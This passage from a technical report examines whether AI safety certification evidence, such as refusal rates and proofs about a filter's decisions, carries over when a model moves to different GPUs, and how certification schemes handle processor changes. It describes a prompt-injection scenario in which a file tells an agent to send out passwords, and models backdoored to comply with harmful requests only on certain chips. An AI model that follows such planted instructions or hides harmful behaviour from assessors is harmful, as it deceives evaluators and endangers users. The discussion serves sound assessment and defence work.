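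Sampling also makes individual verdicts less stable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran four models on 876 harmful prompts, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At higher temperatures, a model picks less likely tokens more often. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. Even with greedy decoding, 5 to 12 percent did, which Larsen attributes to the arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

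The system prompt, which is text the operator places before the user's message, has a more direct effect than rounding because it changes the model's input. It can shift every token's score by a large amount, whereas rounding mostly matters when two tokens are almost tied. Software that turns a model into an agent usually adds its own instructions and tools.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.2 against an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites harmful requests. Running the model inside an agent called CACTUS raised its refusal rate from 10 to 40 percent and cut the attack's success rate from 56 to 36 percent. These figures are rough because the test used only 50 requests. Some other combinations of model and agent were less safe than the model alone.

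Serving programs also differ in how they process scores, reuse stored results and do arithmetic. For *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights with greedy decoding in several serving programs on one H100. One seven-billion-parameter model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points between programs. Scores on ordinary benchmarks differed between programs by up to 16.6 points on the H100 and 17.2 on an L40.

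Moving to another company's chip often requires a different version of the serving software. An assessor who sees the refusal rate change after such a move should therefore check the software before blaming the chip. Running the new software on the old chip, where possible, would separate the two effects.

### A test for carrying over a rate

An assessor can test whether a rate carries over by running the same prompts on both chips and comparing the verdicts in pairs. The sampler, system prompt, serving software and judge should stay the same. If the rate holds, the test provides the evidence about the new chip that the original certificate lacked.

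The calculation is simplest if the model never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

With no failures in 3,000 prompts, the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* reports that strict FP32 versions of its image classifiers changed none of the decisions on 7,854 images, so by the same rule each version changes at most about 0.04 percent of decisions. One conversion tool allowed TF32 by default, and its version of one classifier changed nine decisions.

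The prompts have to be independent. If an assessor writes 100 versions of each of 30 requests, the model may respond to all the versions of a request in the same way, and the 3,000 results could contain little more information than 30 results would.

Most models fail sometimes, so the assessor needs to know whether the new chip makes failures more common. Let c be the number of prompts whose verdict changed from safe to harmful, and b the number that changed from harmful to safe. When the net change is small, the largest plausible rise in the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about

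**(c − b)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c)/n**

Suppose 60 of 3,000 verdicts (2 percent) differ between the two chips, with 30 changing from safe to harmful and 30 from harmful to safe. The net change is 0 and the margin of error is 1.645 × √60/3,000, or 0.0042, so the assessor can exclude a rise in the harmful rate of more than about 0.4 percentage points. If 45 verdicts had changed to harmful and 15 to safe, the limit would be about 1.4 points.

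Pairing makes the test much more precise because it removes the noise from differences between two sets of prompts. If the assessor instead used a separate set of 3,000 prompts on each chip, and the failure rate was 10 percent on both, the limit would be about 1.3 points.

The changes will rarely cancel out exactly, so the assessor should plan for more prompts than this example suggests. If 2 percent of verdicts change at random and the true rate stays the same, a test needs about 5,000 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of excluding a rise of half a percentage point.

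The judge can introduce larger errors than the chip. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports one set of replies with a refusal rate of 53.5 percent when software looked for standard opening phrases and 97.5 percent when a language model judged them. Using the same judge on both chips removes much of this problem, but a judge can still miss a real change.

In the 4-bit test of Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya hand-checked all 101 pairs of replies that the judge had labelled differently and 50 of the 461 pairs that it had labelled alike. The estimated rise in harmful replies was 6.2 points using the judge's labels and 19.4 points using the human labels, with a wide range of 6 to 33 for the human estimate. Most of the higher estimate came from the 50 pairs that the judge had labelled alike. An assessor should therefore check a sample of the pairs labelled alike as well as those labelled differently.

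### Rare failures

A failure rate of 0.1 percent may be high for a large service, because a million harmful requests similar to those in the test would produce 1,000 failures. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would require testing about 300,000 independent prompts without a failure.

Testing each prompt once can also miss infrequent outputs. Joshi and colleagues argue that single deterministic runs systematically underestimate the risk of harmful replies, because some appear only after repeated sampling or rewording. If the deployed model samples at random, the assessor should sample each prompt several times on both chips. The repeats show how often the model fails on a given prompt, but they do not count as additional independent prompts.

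### Prompts chosen by an attacker

The statistical limits apply to prompts like those in the test, but an attacker looks for the prompts most likely to work and can try them repeatedly. One request in Larsen's experiment got full compliance in 8 of 20 runs. If each attempt had an independent 40 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

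Replaying old attacks on a new chip can also mislead testers. Suppose they kept 200 jailbreak prompts because each one worked on the old chip. On the new chip, each prompt can only work again or be refused, so the model can look safer there even if it is just as vulnerable. To find prompts that jailbreak the model only on the new chip, the testers have to repeat the search there.

The supplier of the model could also be the attacker. Pape and colleagues mention security studies in which numerical differences between platforms activated hidden behaviour in language models. A supplier could build a model that refuses harmful requests on the assessor's chip but complies on another, similar to the models that turn malicious after compilation. If the behaviour also needed a secret phrase, random test prompts would probably miss it.

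### Long agent tasks

Kaya, Larsen and Kadadekar all judged single replies, but an agent acts, reads the result and acts again, so one changed token can affect everything that follows. Suppose an agent has to summarise a project and two files look equally relevant. On the old chip it opens the first file and finishes the task. On the new chip it opens the second, which contains a hidden instruction to send the project's passwords to a stranger. The test on the old chip never showed whether the agent would follow that instruction.

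Agents also write long outputs, which almost always diverge between chips in BF16, so more of their verdicts may change. Agent tests are expensive and usually contain fewer tasks. If 60 verdicts changed in a test of 300 tasks, again with no net change, the assessor could rule out only a rise of more than about 4 points, compared with 0.4 points for the same number of changed verdicts among 3,000 single replies.

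## Which hardware changes void the certificate

Few hardware changes void every claim in a certificate. Structural claims about the graph remain valid on any hardware, because a new chip cannot add a data path to a stored file. Almost any hardware change voids a guarantee of bitwise identical outputs. Whether proofs and measured rates still hold depends mostly on how far the new chip can shift the model's scores.

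The table covers changes with a documented example. Premise 2 links the evidence to the computation. Premise 3 concerns the compiler, premise 4 the chip, and premise 5 everything outside the graph.

| Change | Premise it breaks | Claims that lose support | Evidence that would restore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New matrix unit, same number format (A100 to H100) | 4 | Measurements, and proofs whose margin is too small for the new unit | An error limit for the new unit, and a paired test on both chips |
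| Smaller number format (FP16 to FP8) | 2 | Proofs and measurements | A new proof and new measurements for the rounded weights |
| Different built-in tables for exponentials (between NVIDIA designs) | 4 | Proofs and measurements | An error limit for the function, and a paired test |
| Chip from another company (NVIDIA to AMD) | 3 and 4 | Proofs, measurements and physical claims | An error limit, a paired test, and new timing and isolation tests |
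| One model split over more chips | 5 | Measurements, physical claims, and proofs that assume one order of addition | A fixed order across chips, or a paired test |
| Part of a chip instead of the whole (a partitioned A100) | 5 | Measurements and physical claims | Matching outputs, and timing and isolation tests |
| No hardware protection that a security claim relied on (such as tag bits) | 4 | Physical claims about isolation | A security evaluation of the replacement |
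| Smaller or faster chip with the same matrix unit (A100 to A30) | Often none | Physical claims about timing | New timing tests |

The graph alone can't establish a structural claim about the running program. Most new chips need new compiler code, so someone has to check the compiled program's data paths again, whichever row applies.

### How a matrix unit adds

NVIDIA does not publish the exact arithmetic of its matrix units, so researchers have worked it out by giving the units carefully chosen numbers. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, describe the units of eleven NVIDIA GPUs. An A100 adds 16-bit products in groups of eight:

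1. It multiplies each pair of numbers exactly.
2. It finds the largest of the eight products and the running total, and lines the other numbers up with it.
3. It cuts off any digits more than 24 binary places below the leading digit of the largest number.
4. It adds all nine numbers, converts the result to FP32 by cutting off the extra digits, and keeps this as the new running total.

The order still matters between groups, but not within a group, because after step 3 all nine numbers are whole multiples of the same small unit. Cutting off digits also differs from the usual IEEE 754 rounding to the nearest number.

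Other NVIDIA chips follow the same steps with different group sizes and widths.

| Chip | 16-bit products per group | Binary places kept | FP8 products per group | Binary places kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | No FP8 | No FP8 |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | No FP8 | No FP8 |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

Suppose the eight products are 2^25, −2^25, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the exact sum is 4. A V100 adds the first four to get 0, then adds the four 1s and returns 4. An A100 aligns all eight to 2^25 and keeps 24 binary places below it. The last of those places is worth 2, so the A100 truncates each 1 to 0 and returns 0. An H100 keeps one more place, worth 1, and returns 4.

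The A100 is therefore less accurate than its predecessor on this sum, even though it keeps more digits, so an assessor cannot assume that a newer chip will be at least as accurate on every input. The same is true of newer software for these units. Valpey and colleagues (2025) analysed two algorithms that use FP16 matrix units to speed up single-precision multiplication, and found that the newer one is less accurate for certain inputs, although it was meant to be more accurate.

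Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*, used a different method and found the same group sizes: the V100 adds 5 numbers at a time, the A100 adds 9 and the H100 adds 17, including the running total. The A100 and H100 both use an instruction named HMMA.16816, but Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, found that the A100 carries it out in two stages and the H100 in one. The same compiled instruction could therefore give different results on the two chips.

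Even the group size and width do not fully determine the answer. An A100 can compute 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5 or as 2.25 × 1. When Khattak and Mikaitis added three tiny products, together worth 2^−22, to each version, the chip kept them with 1.5 × 1.5 but lost them with 2.25 × 1. This happens because the unit aligns products by the exponents of the two inputs, and 2.25 has a larger exponent than 1.5. An IR that specified only the products and the order of addition would not capture this difference.

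A portable instruction can also compile to a different hardware instruction on a different chip. Valpey and colleagues found a PTX instruction that used the matrix unit on earlier GPUs but not on the A100's generation. The program still ran, but on a part of the chip with different arithmetic.

### Whether a proof still holds

Murray's any-order limit on rounding errors does not cover these units, because it assumes the chip rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent. The four steps above lead to a similar limit.

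In a group of N products, at most N + 1 numbers lose digits. Each loses less than 2^−f times the largest number, where f is the number of binary places the unit keeps. Converting the result to FP32 loses at most another 2^−23 of it. A sum of n products has n/N groups, so if the products' absolute values add up to S, the total error is at most

**e = (n/N) × ((N + 1) × 2^−f + 2^−23) × S**

This limit does not depend on how a library groups the products. If the library splits the sum into several parts and adds them at the end, e grows only slightly.

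For example, a simple filter might mark messages as harmful or harmless. It checks each message for 4,096 phrases, recording 1 for each phrase it finds and 0 for the rest. It then multiplies these numbers by two sets of FP16 weights to get two scores, which it keeps in FP32. The absolute values of the weights in each set add up to 1, so S is at most 1.

Suppose a verifier has proved that, in exact arithmetic, "harmful" leads by at least 0.001 for every message containing three or more phrases from a list of threats. The decision holds on a chip if this margin is more than 2e.

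| Chip and format | 2e | Is a margin of 0.001 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| V100, FP16 | 0.0015 | No |
| A100, FP16 | 0.0007 | Yes |
| H100 or B200, FP16 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| H100, FP8 | 1.0 | No |
| B200, FP8 | 0.0003 | Yes, if the proof covers the FP8 weights |

The newer chips have smaller error limits in FP16 partly because they convert the running total to FP32 less often. A chip with a smaller limit can still have a larger error on a particular sum, as in the earlier example.

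The certificate would be more portable if it stated that the proof holds on any hardware whose error on these sums is below 0.0005, instead of listing chips. An assessor of a future chip would then need only the chip's group size and width, or a guarantee from its maker.

### Eight-bit formats

Moving to FP8 changes the weights, so the old evidence is about a different computation. The E4M3 variant keeps three fraction bits, so rounding can change a weight by about 6 percent. In the worst case, this changes each of the filter's scores by about 0.06, 60 times the proved margin.

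The hardware can also change the result. Suppose a sum contains one product of 16,384 and 31 products of 1, for an exact total of 16,415. The H100's FP8 unit keeps 13 binary places, so when the largest product is 16,384, it drops any part of a product smaller than 2. It therefore loses all the 1s and returns 16,384, while a B200 returns 16,415.

The H100 can also return 16,415, because it has two ways to multiply FP8 numbers. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one instruction uses the FP8 unit, while an older one converts the numbers to FP16 and uses the wider 16-bit unit. Whoever writes or compiles the program chooses the instruction. A certificate for an FP8 model on the H100 would therefore have to name the instruction as well as the chip.

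*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the H100's reduced precision, which others had blamed for lower accuracy in models trained with FP8. It also found the same weakness in the L40S's generation but not in the B200's. NVIDIA offers a slower setting on the H100 that periodically moves the running total to higher precision. An operator who turns this setting off for speed could void a proof without replacing any hardware.

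### One filter on three chips

Suppose an assessor certifies the filter on an A100 in FP16, and the operator later moves it to an H100 and then a B200. The certificate makes five claims:

- Only the message and the stored weights influence the scores.
- "Harmful" wins for every message with three or more listed threats.
- The filter misses 60 of 3,000 harmful test messages, or 2 percent.
- Every test message gets exactly the recorded scores.
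- Each answer takes less than 5 milliseconds.

Moving from the A100 to the H100 doesn't change the graph, so the first claim still holds for it, but someone has to check the newly compiled program. The proof carries over because 0.001 is more than 2e on the H100. The promise of exact scores is void because the H100 adds products in larger groups and keeps more digits. The timing claim is also void until someone times the filter on the H100, although it will probably hold.

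The miss rate needs less work than a full retest. Let e₁ be the error limit on the old chip and e₂ the limit on the new one. A message gets the same verdict on both if its recorded margin is more than

**2 × (e₁ + e₂)**

For these two chips, that is about 0.001. The assessor can use the recorded scores to find the messages with smaller margins and rerun only those. If there are five, the other 2,995 verdicts cannot change, so the assessor knows before rerunning anything that the miss rate can move by at most 0.17 percentage points.

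Khattak and Mikaitis found that the matrix units of the H100 and the B200 behave identically for 16-bit inputs, so the proof carries over again when the model moves to the B200. The scores may well match those from the H100 bit for bit, but NVIDIA does not promise identical results, and its libraries might divide the sums differently on the B200. The assessor can check by rerunning the test messages. If all 3,000 scores match, the miss rate carries over without new labels.

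The operator now keeps the B200 but rounds the weights from FP16 to FP8 to save memory. This voids more of the certificate than either change of chip, because someone has to repeat both the proof and the measurement for the new weights.

| Claim | H100, FP16 | B200, FP16 | B200, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What influences the scores | Holds for the graph | Holds for the graph | Holds for the graph |
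| Proof about threats | Holds | Holds | Void |
| Miss rate | Holds after checking close decisions | Holds after checking close decisions | Void |
| Exact scores | Void | Void | Void |
| Time per answer | Void until timed | Void until timed | Void until timed |

The order of the moves matters too. If the H100 broke down, the operator might switch to an old V100, much as the company in the earlier payroll example fell back on a POWER5 machine. The filter would still run, but the proof would be void because 2e on a V100 is larger than the margin.

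The filter has a single layer, so rounding errors cannot build up as they do in a deeper network. For a language model, an assessor would probably need the paired test for nearly every verdict.

### A chip from another company

AMD's matrix units differ from NVIDIA's and from one another. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani tested three generations with 16-bit inputs in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026).

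| AMD chip | How it adds FP16 products |
|---|---|
| MI100 | Adds four products and the running total exactly, then rounds once to the nearest number |
| MI250 | Adds products in pairs, rounding each time, and replaces very small numbers with zero |
| MI300X | Adds eight products after cutting off digits, then adds the running total, with some steps rounding down |

The MI250's treatment of very small numbers could affect the filter's scores. In FP16, these are numbers below about 0.00006. The filter's average weight is about 0.00024, so some weights could easily fall below that limit. If a message contained 40 phrases with weights of 0.00005, the MI250 would leave 0.002 out of its score, which is twice the proved margin. The error limit from the previous calculation doesn't account for this, because it holds only if the chip multiplies the stored numbers exactly.

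*MMA-Sim* links the same behaviour to reports of poor training results on that generation of AMD chips. Khattak and colleagues found that the MI300X handles small FP16 numbers normally again. A model could therefore lose accuracy when its owner moves it from an MI100 to an MI250 and regain it on an MI300X.

On the MI300X, reversing every sign in a sum can change the magnitude of the result as well as its sign. If the chip adds 1 and a number slightly larger than 2^−24, it can return 1, but if both numbers are negative, it returns −(1 + 2^−23). Over many sums, this could push scores in one direction, and Xie, Wang and colleagues warn that it can introduce noticeable bias in certain conditions. AMD changed the rounding for FP8 on the same chip, which reduces the problem.

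Khattak and colleagues conclude that software cannot make the results of matrix units match across devices. This applies to the 8-bit and 16-bit formats that most AI models use. But they also found that AMD's matrix units process FP32 inputs as a chain of fused multiply-adds, one product at a time, on all three generations. ReproFuse relies on the same operation and avoids NVIDIA's matrix units to get it. A version for AMD chips might therefore be able to use the matrix units and still produce the same bits, but this would need testing.

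Switching to another company's hardware also means changing the compiler and libraries, which breaks premise 3 as well as premise 4. But it doesn't always have a larger effect than switching between processors from the same company. Xie, Gao and colleagues compared the order in which NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, adds up products on three ordinary processors. For a small matrix-vector multiplication, NumPy used the same order on an Intel and an AMD processor with 24 virtual cores each, but a different order on a second Intel processor with 40.

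### More chips, or part of one

A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes in BF16, so an operator who moves it to chips with less memory may have to split it across more of them. Each chip then adds part of a long sum, and the network between the chips combines the parts. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) lists this communication among the factors that can introduce their own order of addition. The scores can therefore change even if all the chips are identical and work perfectly.

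Splitting a model across chips also affects physical claims, because data then travels between the chips. A claim that one customer's text stays separate from another's has to cover these connections and the memory of every chip.

Using only part of a chip can change the results too. An operator can divide an NVIDIA A100 into several virtual GPUs. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of three image classifiers on a whole A100 and on a 40-gigabyte partition of one. The outputs were bitwise identical for ResNet-18 but differed for a vision transformer and EfficientNetV2-S.

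Both versions use the same kind of chip with the same matrix units. When their outputs differ, the likely cause is that a partition has fewer processors, and libraries often use the number of processors to decide how to divide a sum. For ResNet-18, the libraries may have made the same choices in both cases. An assessor therefore has to compare the outputs for each model, because a match for one network does not show that another will match.

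A certificate about an AI model's exact outputs should specify whether it covers partitioned chips, as the AS/400 line's 2005 certificate did for partitioned machines.

### Changes that usually do no harm

A faster clock makes a chip perform the same operations sooner without changing how they round, so proofs should still hold and exact outputs should stay the same. The exception is a routine whose threads add their results in the order they finish, but a certificate could not have promised exact outputs for such a routine anyway.

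Even a faster chip needs a new timing test if the certificate sets a deadline. In Gauffriau and colleagues' tests, the slowest run took more than three times as long as the fastest on the same board, so an assessor cannot calculate the new worst case from clock speed alone.

Switching to a smaller version of a chip can also leave the certificate valid. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the A2 and A30 add 16-bit products in exactly the same way as the A100. The L40S data-centre GPU and the much smaller RTX 1000 gave identical results for ten million random inputs.

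But identical hardware arithmetic does not guarantee identical outputs. The A100 and L40S have matching 16-bit units, yet they gave different results on all seven test multiplications when Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast, which avoids the matrix units. The A100 and H100 differed on only four. NVIDIA's library used different routines on the A100 and L40S, and this mattered more than the chips' similarity.

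Simple sums are more consistent across GPUs than matrix multiplications. Xie, Gao and colleagues found that PyTorch's summation function added single-precision numbers in the same order on the V100, A100 and H100. A certificate for a program that used only such sums could cover all three GPUs, at least for the version of PyTorch they tested.

Some new hardware could even make evidence more reliable. *Impacts of floating point non associativity on reproducibility* examines how GPU results vary from run to run and evaluates Groq's LPU, a chip with deterministic execution, as a remedy. On such a chip, an assessor would need to run each test only once to know what the model does with that input. However, the results might not match those from the GPU used for the original certification.

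### Finding out how a chip adds

An assessor who wants to restore a claim needs to know what the new chip does. If its maker does not publish the details, the assessor can find most of them by testing.

Xie, Gao and colleagues find the order in which a chip adds numbers by giving it a list of 1s with two entries replaced by a huge number and its negative. Any 1 that the chip adds to a huge number disappears, so the result counts the 1s added after the two huge numbers have cancelled. For example, if the list is a huge number, its negative and a single 1, in that order, adding from left to right gives 1, but adding the 1 before the huge numbers cancel gives 0. By moving the two huge numbers to different places in the list, their program can reconstruct the whole order. This took about a second for a sum of 8,192 numbers, while trying every possible order could take more than a day for 16.

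Badash and colleagues built emulators of NVIDIA's matrix units, tested them on 100,000 random multiplications and found no mismatch. Before buying a new chip, an operator could use an emulator to see how the chip's arithmetic would change the scores. But Badash and colleagues have not yet built their emulators into a complete model, and they leave attention and convolutions to later work.

Emulators have been tested but not proved correct. A sum of 16 FP8 products has about 10^77 possible inputs, and Khattak and Mikaitis tried about ten million of them. They missed one rule about extremely small products until a user reported a mismatch. In their AMD work, Khattak and colleagues found that an earlier description of the MI300X was wrong by one binary place, although the program published with it was right.

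The introduction to *Hawkeye* contains a similar slip. It gives the sum 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001 as an example that returns 0 on an L40S and about 0.002 on an A100. Yet Badash and colleagues later report that the two chips add in the same way. The widths that Khattak and Mikaitis measured imply that both should return 0 and that an H100 should return about 0.002. A certificate for exact outputs cannot tolerate even small mistakes like these. A specification from the chip's maker would be much better evidence.

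*CertiSum* (2026) relies on a more radical solution, exact accumulation, in which the running total is wide enough to hold every digit and the chip rounds only once, at the end. An exact sum is the same in any order, so every chip that works this way returns the same bits, no matter how it groups the products or how many chips share the work.

The width needed for exact addition depends on the number format. FP16 products range from 2^−48 to almost 2^32, so a signed sum of 4,096 of them needs about 93 bits. BF16 has a much wider range and needs more than 500. A 4-bit format with a maximum of 6 needs only about 21, if all the numbers share one scale. Adopting a smaller format voids old certificates, but it could make new ones much more portable, because exact addition needs fewer bits. *CertiSum* applies the idea to training in MXFP4, a 4-bit format.

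The MI100 partly achieves this. It adds each group of four FP16 products exactly but rounds between groups, so the order of the groups still affects the result.

### When the model's maker is dishonest

So far, changing the chip has altered a model's decisions only by accident. If the model's maker is honest, these accidents happen when two scores are almost equal, and they should be about as common in the test set as in similar real use. A paired test on enough prompts can then put an upper bound on how much a measured rate has changed.

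A dishonest maker can choose which inputs get different answers on different hardware. Möller and colleagues have built image classifiers whose answers to chosen inputs depend on the GPU. Testing such a model on one chip reveals little about its behavior on another. A random sample is very unlikely to contain the chosen inputs, and even if it did, the model could answer them correctly on the assessor's chip.

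A larger sample would not solve this. Suppose a maker chooses 5 images, and an assessor tests a million others on both chips and finds no difference. The assessor can reasonably conclude that the two chips almost always agree on ordinary images. But if one of the 5 is the photograph that opens a door, the certificate might need to cover those images too.

The evidence therefore has to cover every input, not just a sample. A proof with a margin above 2e covers every input in its scope, whoever made the model, as long as e is correct for the new chip. Exact accumulation would also work if every other step were equally exact, because there would then be no difference between chips to exploit.

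If neither is available, the operator can check each decision as the model makes it. When the margin on the deployed chip is more than 2 × (e₁ + e₂), the certified chip would have given the same answer. The operator could send the remaining decisions to a person or rerun them on the certified chip. This works for the message filter, where the threshold is about 0.001. For a large model, the error limits may be so loose that almost every margin falls below the threshold, and the operator would have to keep using the certified chip for any decision an attacker might want to change.

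## How certification rules treat a changed processor

Certification bodies already have rules for products that move to new processors. The rules differ in who judges the change and how much testing the developer must repeat. Regulators wrote most of them for ordinary software, so an AI model's certificate would need more information.

### Common Criteria

Under the Common Criteria, the standard behind the 2005 i5/OS certificate, a developer who changes a certified product can ask to extend the certificate. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the committee that maintains the standard (CCDB), sets the minimum rules for this. The developer lists the changes and the evidence they affect in an impact analysis, and reruns its own tests. The national certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major.

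If the changes are minor, the certification body adds the new version to the existing certificate. If they are major, an independent evaluator must re-examine the product, reusing earlier results that still apply, and the certification body issues a new certificate.

A new processor could be a minor or a major change. CCDB says that a change to hardware outside the certified product would likely be minor if the interface stays the same, and likely major if the interface changes too. In 2005 the three computers were part of the certified product, so this example would not have helped IBM add a fourth.

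If a certificate covered an AI model's graph, the chip would be outside the certified product and the IR would be the interface between them. Read literally, the example would class almost every new chip as a minor change, even one that adds numbers in a different order and so breaks a promise of exact outputs. Under the general rule, which is stricter, a change is minor only if its effect on assurance is too small to require new work by an evaluator. CCDB also warns that changing a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on assurance. An assessor should therefore treat rounding and reduction order as part of the interface whenever a certified claim depends on them.

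Several minor changes can together amount to a major one. IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, tells developers to compare each new version with the originally certified product as well as with the previous version. The same precaution makes sense when a model moves to a new chip. If a model moves five times, and each move is allowed to raise its rate of harmful replies by half a percentage point, the total rise could reach 2.5 points even though every comparison with the previous chip was acceptable.

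The 2021 rules generally allowed such extensions for two years after certification. The 2024 version, which IPA published in Japanese as CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), keeps the hardware example but allows extensions until the original certificate expires. An extension never covers attack methods discovered since the original evaluation, which require a separate reassessment even if the product and its hardware have not changed.

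### Cryptographic modules

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and a validation programme at NIST, the US standards institute, reviews the results. Each certificate entry lists the operating environments in which a laboratory tested the module.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) allows vendors to move unchanged software to a new processor in two ways. In one, a laboratory repeats the algorithm tests on the new processor and runs the full set of regression tests, which check that the module still works as before. The programme then adds the new environment to the certificate entry, with the same assurance as the original.

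In the other, called vendor affirmation, the vendor recompiles the module and declares that it still complies. At the lowest security level, the declaration can cover any general-purpose processor that runs the listed operating system or a compatible one, as long as the source code needs no changes. The vendor bears all responsibility, and customers use the module at their own risk. The programme "makes no statement" about whether the module works correctly there or how strong its keys are.

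Vendor affirmation therefore lets software move to a new processor without carrying over the assurance, much as retranslation did on the AS/400. wolfSSL, a software vendor with a commercial interest in the question, argues that relying on vendor affirmation could damage trust in the programme. The objection seems fair if customers who see the word "validated" assume that someone tested their processor.

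The rules for hardware modules depend on which component differs between versions. If two versions differ only in hard drive capacity, the laboratory analyses the difference and confirms that both versions exist. If one has a hard drive and the other a solid-state drive, the laboratory must run all the regression tests. It must also run them all if the main processors differ, even if the vendor argues that the processors are equivalent.

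NIST also keeps a "known" list of accelerators, the special instructions that many processors have to speed up encryption. Under guidance that NIST updated in August 2026, new submissions must use accelerators from this list, which identifies them by processor family and microarchitecture (the processor's internal design). The same level of detail would be sensible for matrix units, because Khattak and Mikaitis found that the A2, A30 and A100 add 16-bit products in the same way.

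### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C, a standard published by RTCA in 2011, as a basis for approving airborne software. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results. Some tests have to run on the target computer because certain errors appear only there.

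Under section 12.1.3 of DO-178C, when the processor changes, the developer may not reuse earlier results about the interface between hardware and software and must repeat the tests that run the two together. Under the same section, if a different compiler or different compiler options produce different instructions, results based on the old instructions may not be valid.

A developer could therefore keep the requirements and the source code reviews but would have to repeat much of the testing, even if the system retranslated the program automatically, as the AS/400 did.

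For the helicopter weight estimator, Valot and colleagues kept the trained weights in a separate data file, which DO-178C allows, so they can retrain the model without redoing the evidence for the code. The aircraft computer checks the file's checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, when it powers on. The engineers chose not to store the weights on the aircraft in ONNX or a similar format because they considered these formats unsuitable for long-term support, and because exporting to them adds complexity and the risk of mistakes.

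### The draft aviation standard for machine learning

A trained network does not fit DO-178C well, because its weights come from data and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, are writing a joint standard to fill this gap, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

The draft's main objective for the step from trained model to aircraft computer is to preserve the model's semantics on the final hardware. According to Gauffriau and colleagues, the draft requires an unambiguous model description that does not depend on any training framework. Developers must also know in advance which processor will run each part of the model and when. They must then follow the usual aviation standards for the code, which include predictable running times. With a new chip, they could keep the model description but would need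 to redo the timing analysis and the allocation of the model's parts to processors.

The standard is late. In August 2025 the committee told the US Federal Aviation Administration that it aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). Public comments on the draft closed in mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's annual report of June 2026 still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026), and it was probably still a draft in late 2026. A EUROCAE schedule lists supporting information as due only in June 2027. Meanwhile, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, is moving toward separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation.

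### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a conformity assessment before selling them, and a new one after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

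These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

A new chip would not automatically count as a substantial modification, because it does not change what the system is for. It would count if the provider had not planned the change and it affected compliance, for example by making the system less accurate than Article 15 requires. Either way, the provider would have to update the technical documentation, which must describe the hardware the system is meant to run on.

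The definition is unclear about cases where a new chip voids the evidence of compliance but the system may still comply. If "affected" means that the system has become non-compliant, the provider could run a paired test and continue if it found no meaningful difference. If losing the evidence is enough, almost any unplanned move of a language model to a different chip would require a new assessment. The first reading seems more natural because the definition refers to compliance, not proof of it. But the provider would still need evidence that the system complies.

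A provider can avoid most of this uncertainty by planning for new chips in the initial assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be, so it is unclear whether a plan covering "any chip that passes this test" would be enough. Under Article 25, an operator who makes a substantial modification to someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. A hospital or bank that moves a purchased model to new hardware could therefore become responsible for the whole system.

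### Medical devices with planned changes

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device cleared through the common 510(k) route needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A new processor does not automatically count as such a change. The manufacturer first decides whether it does, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may disagree.

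Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes each change and the tests for it and assesses the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without another submission.

A plan could in principle cover a move to a named chip, with a test that the device must pass first. It is less clear whether the FDA would accept a plan for chips that do not exist yet, because under its 2024 guidance on plans for AI devices, the changes should be specific and the manufacturer should be able to verify them. A precise numerical limit on the chip's error might help, because it would specify the permitted effect on the device even though the chip was unknown.

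| Scheme | Who decides | What a new processor alone requires |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | National certification body | The developer's own tests, or a new evaluation if the change is major |
| FIPS 140-3, software | Validation programme, or the vendor on its own responsibility | Algorithm and regression tests, or only the vendor's declaration |
| FIPS 140-3, hardware | Validation programme | All regression tests |
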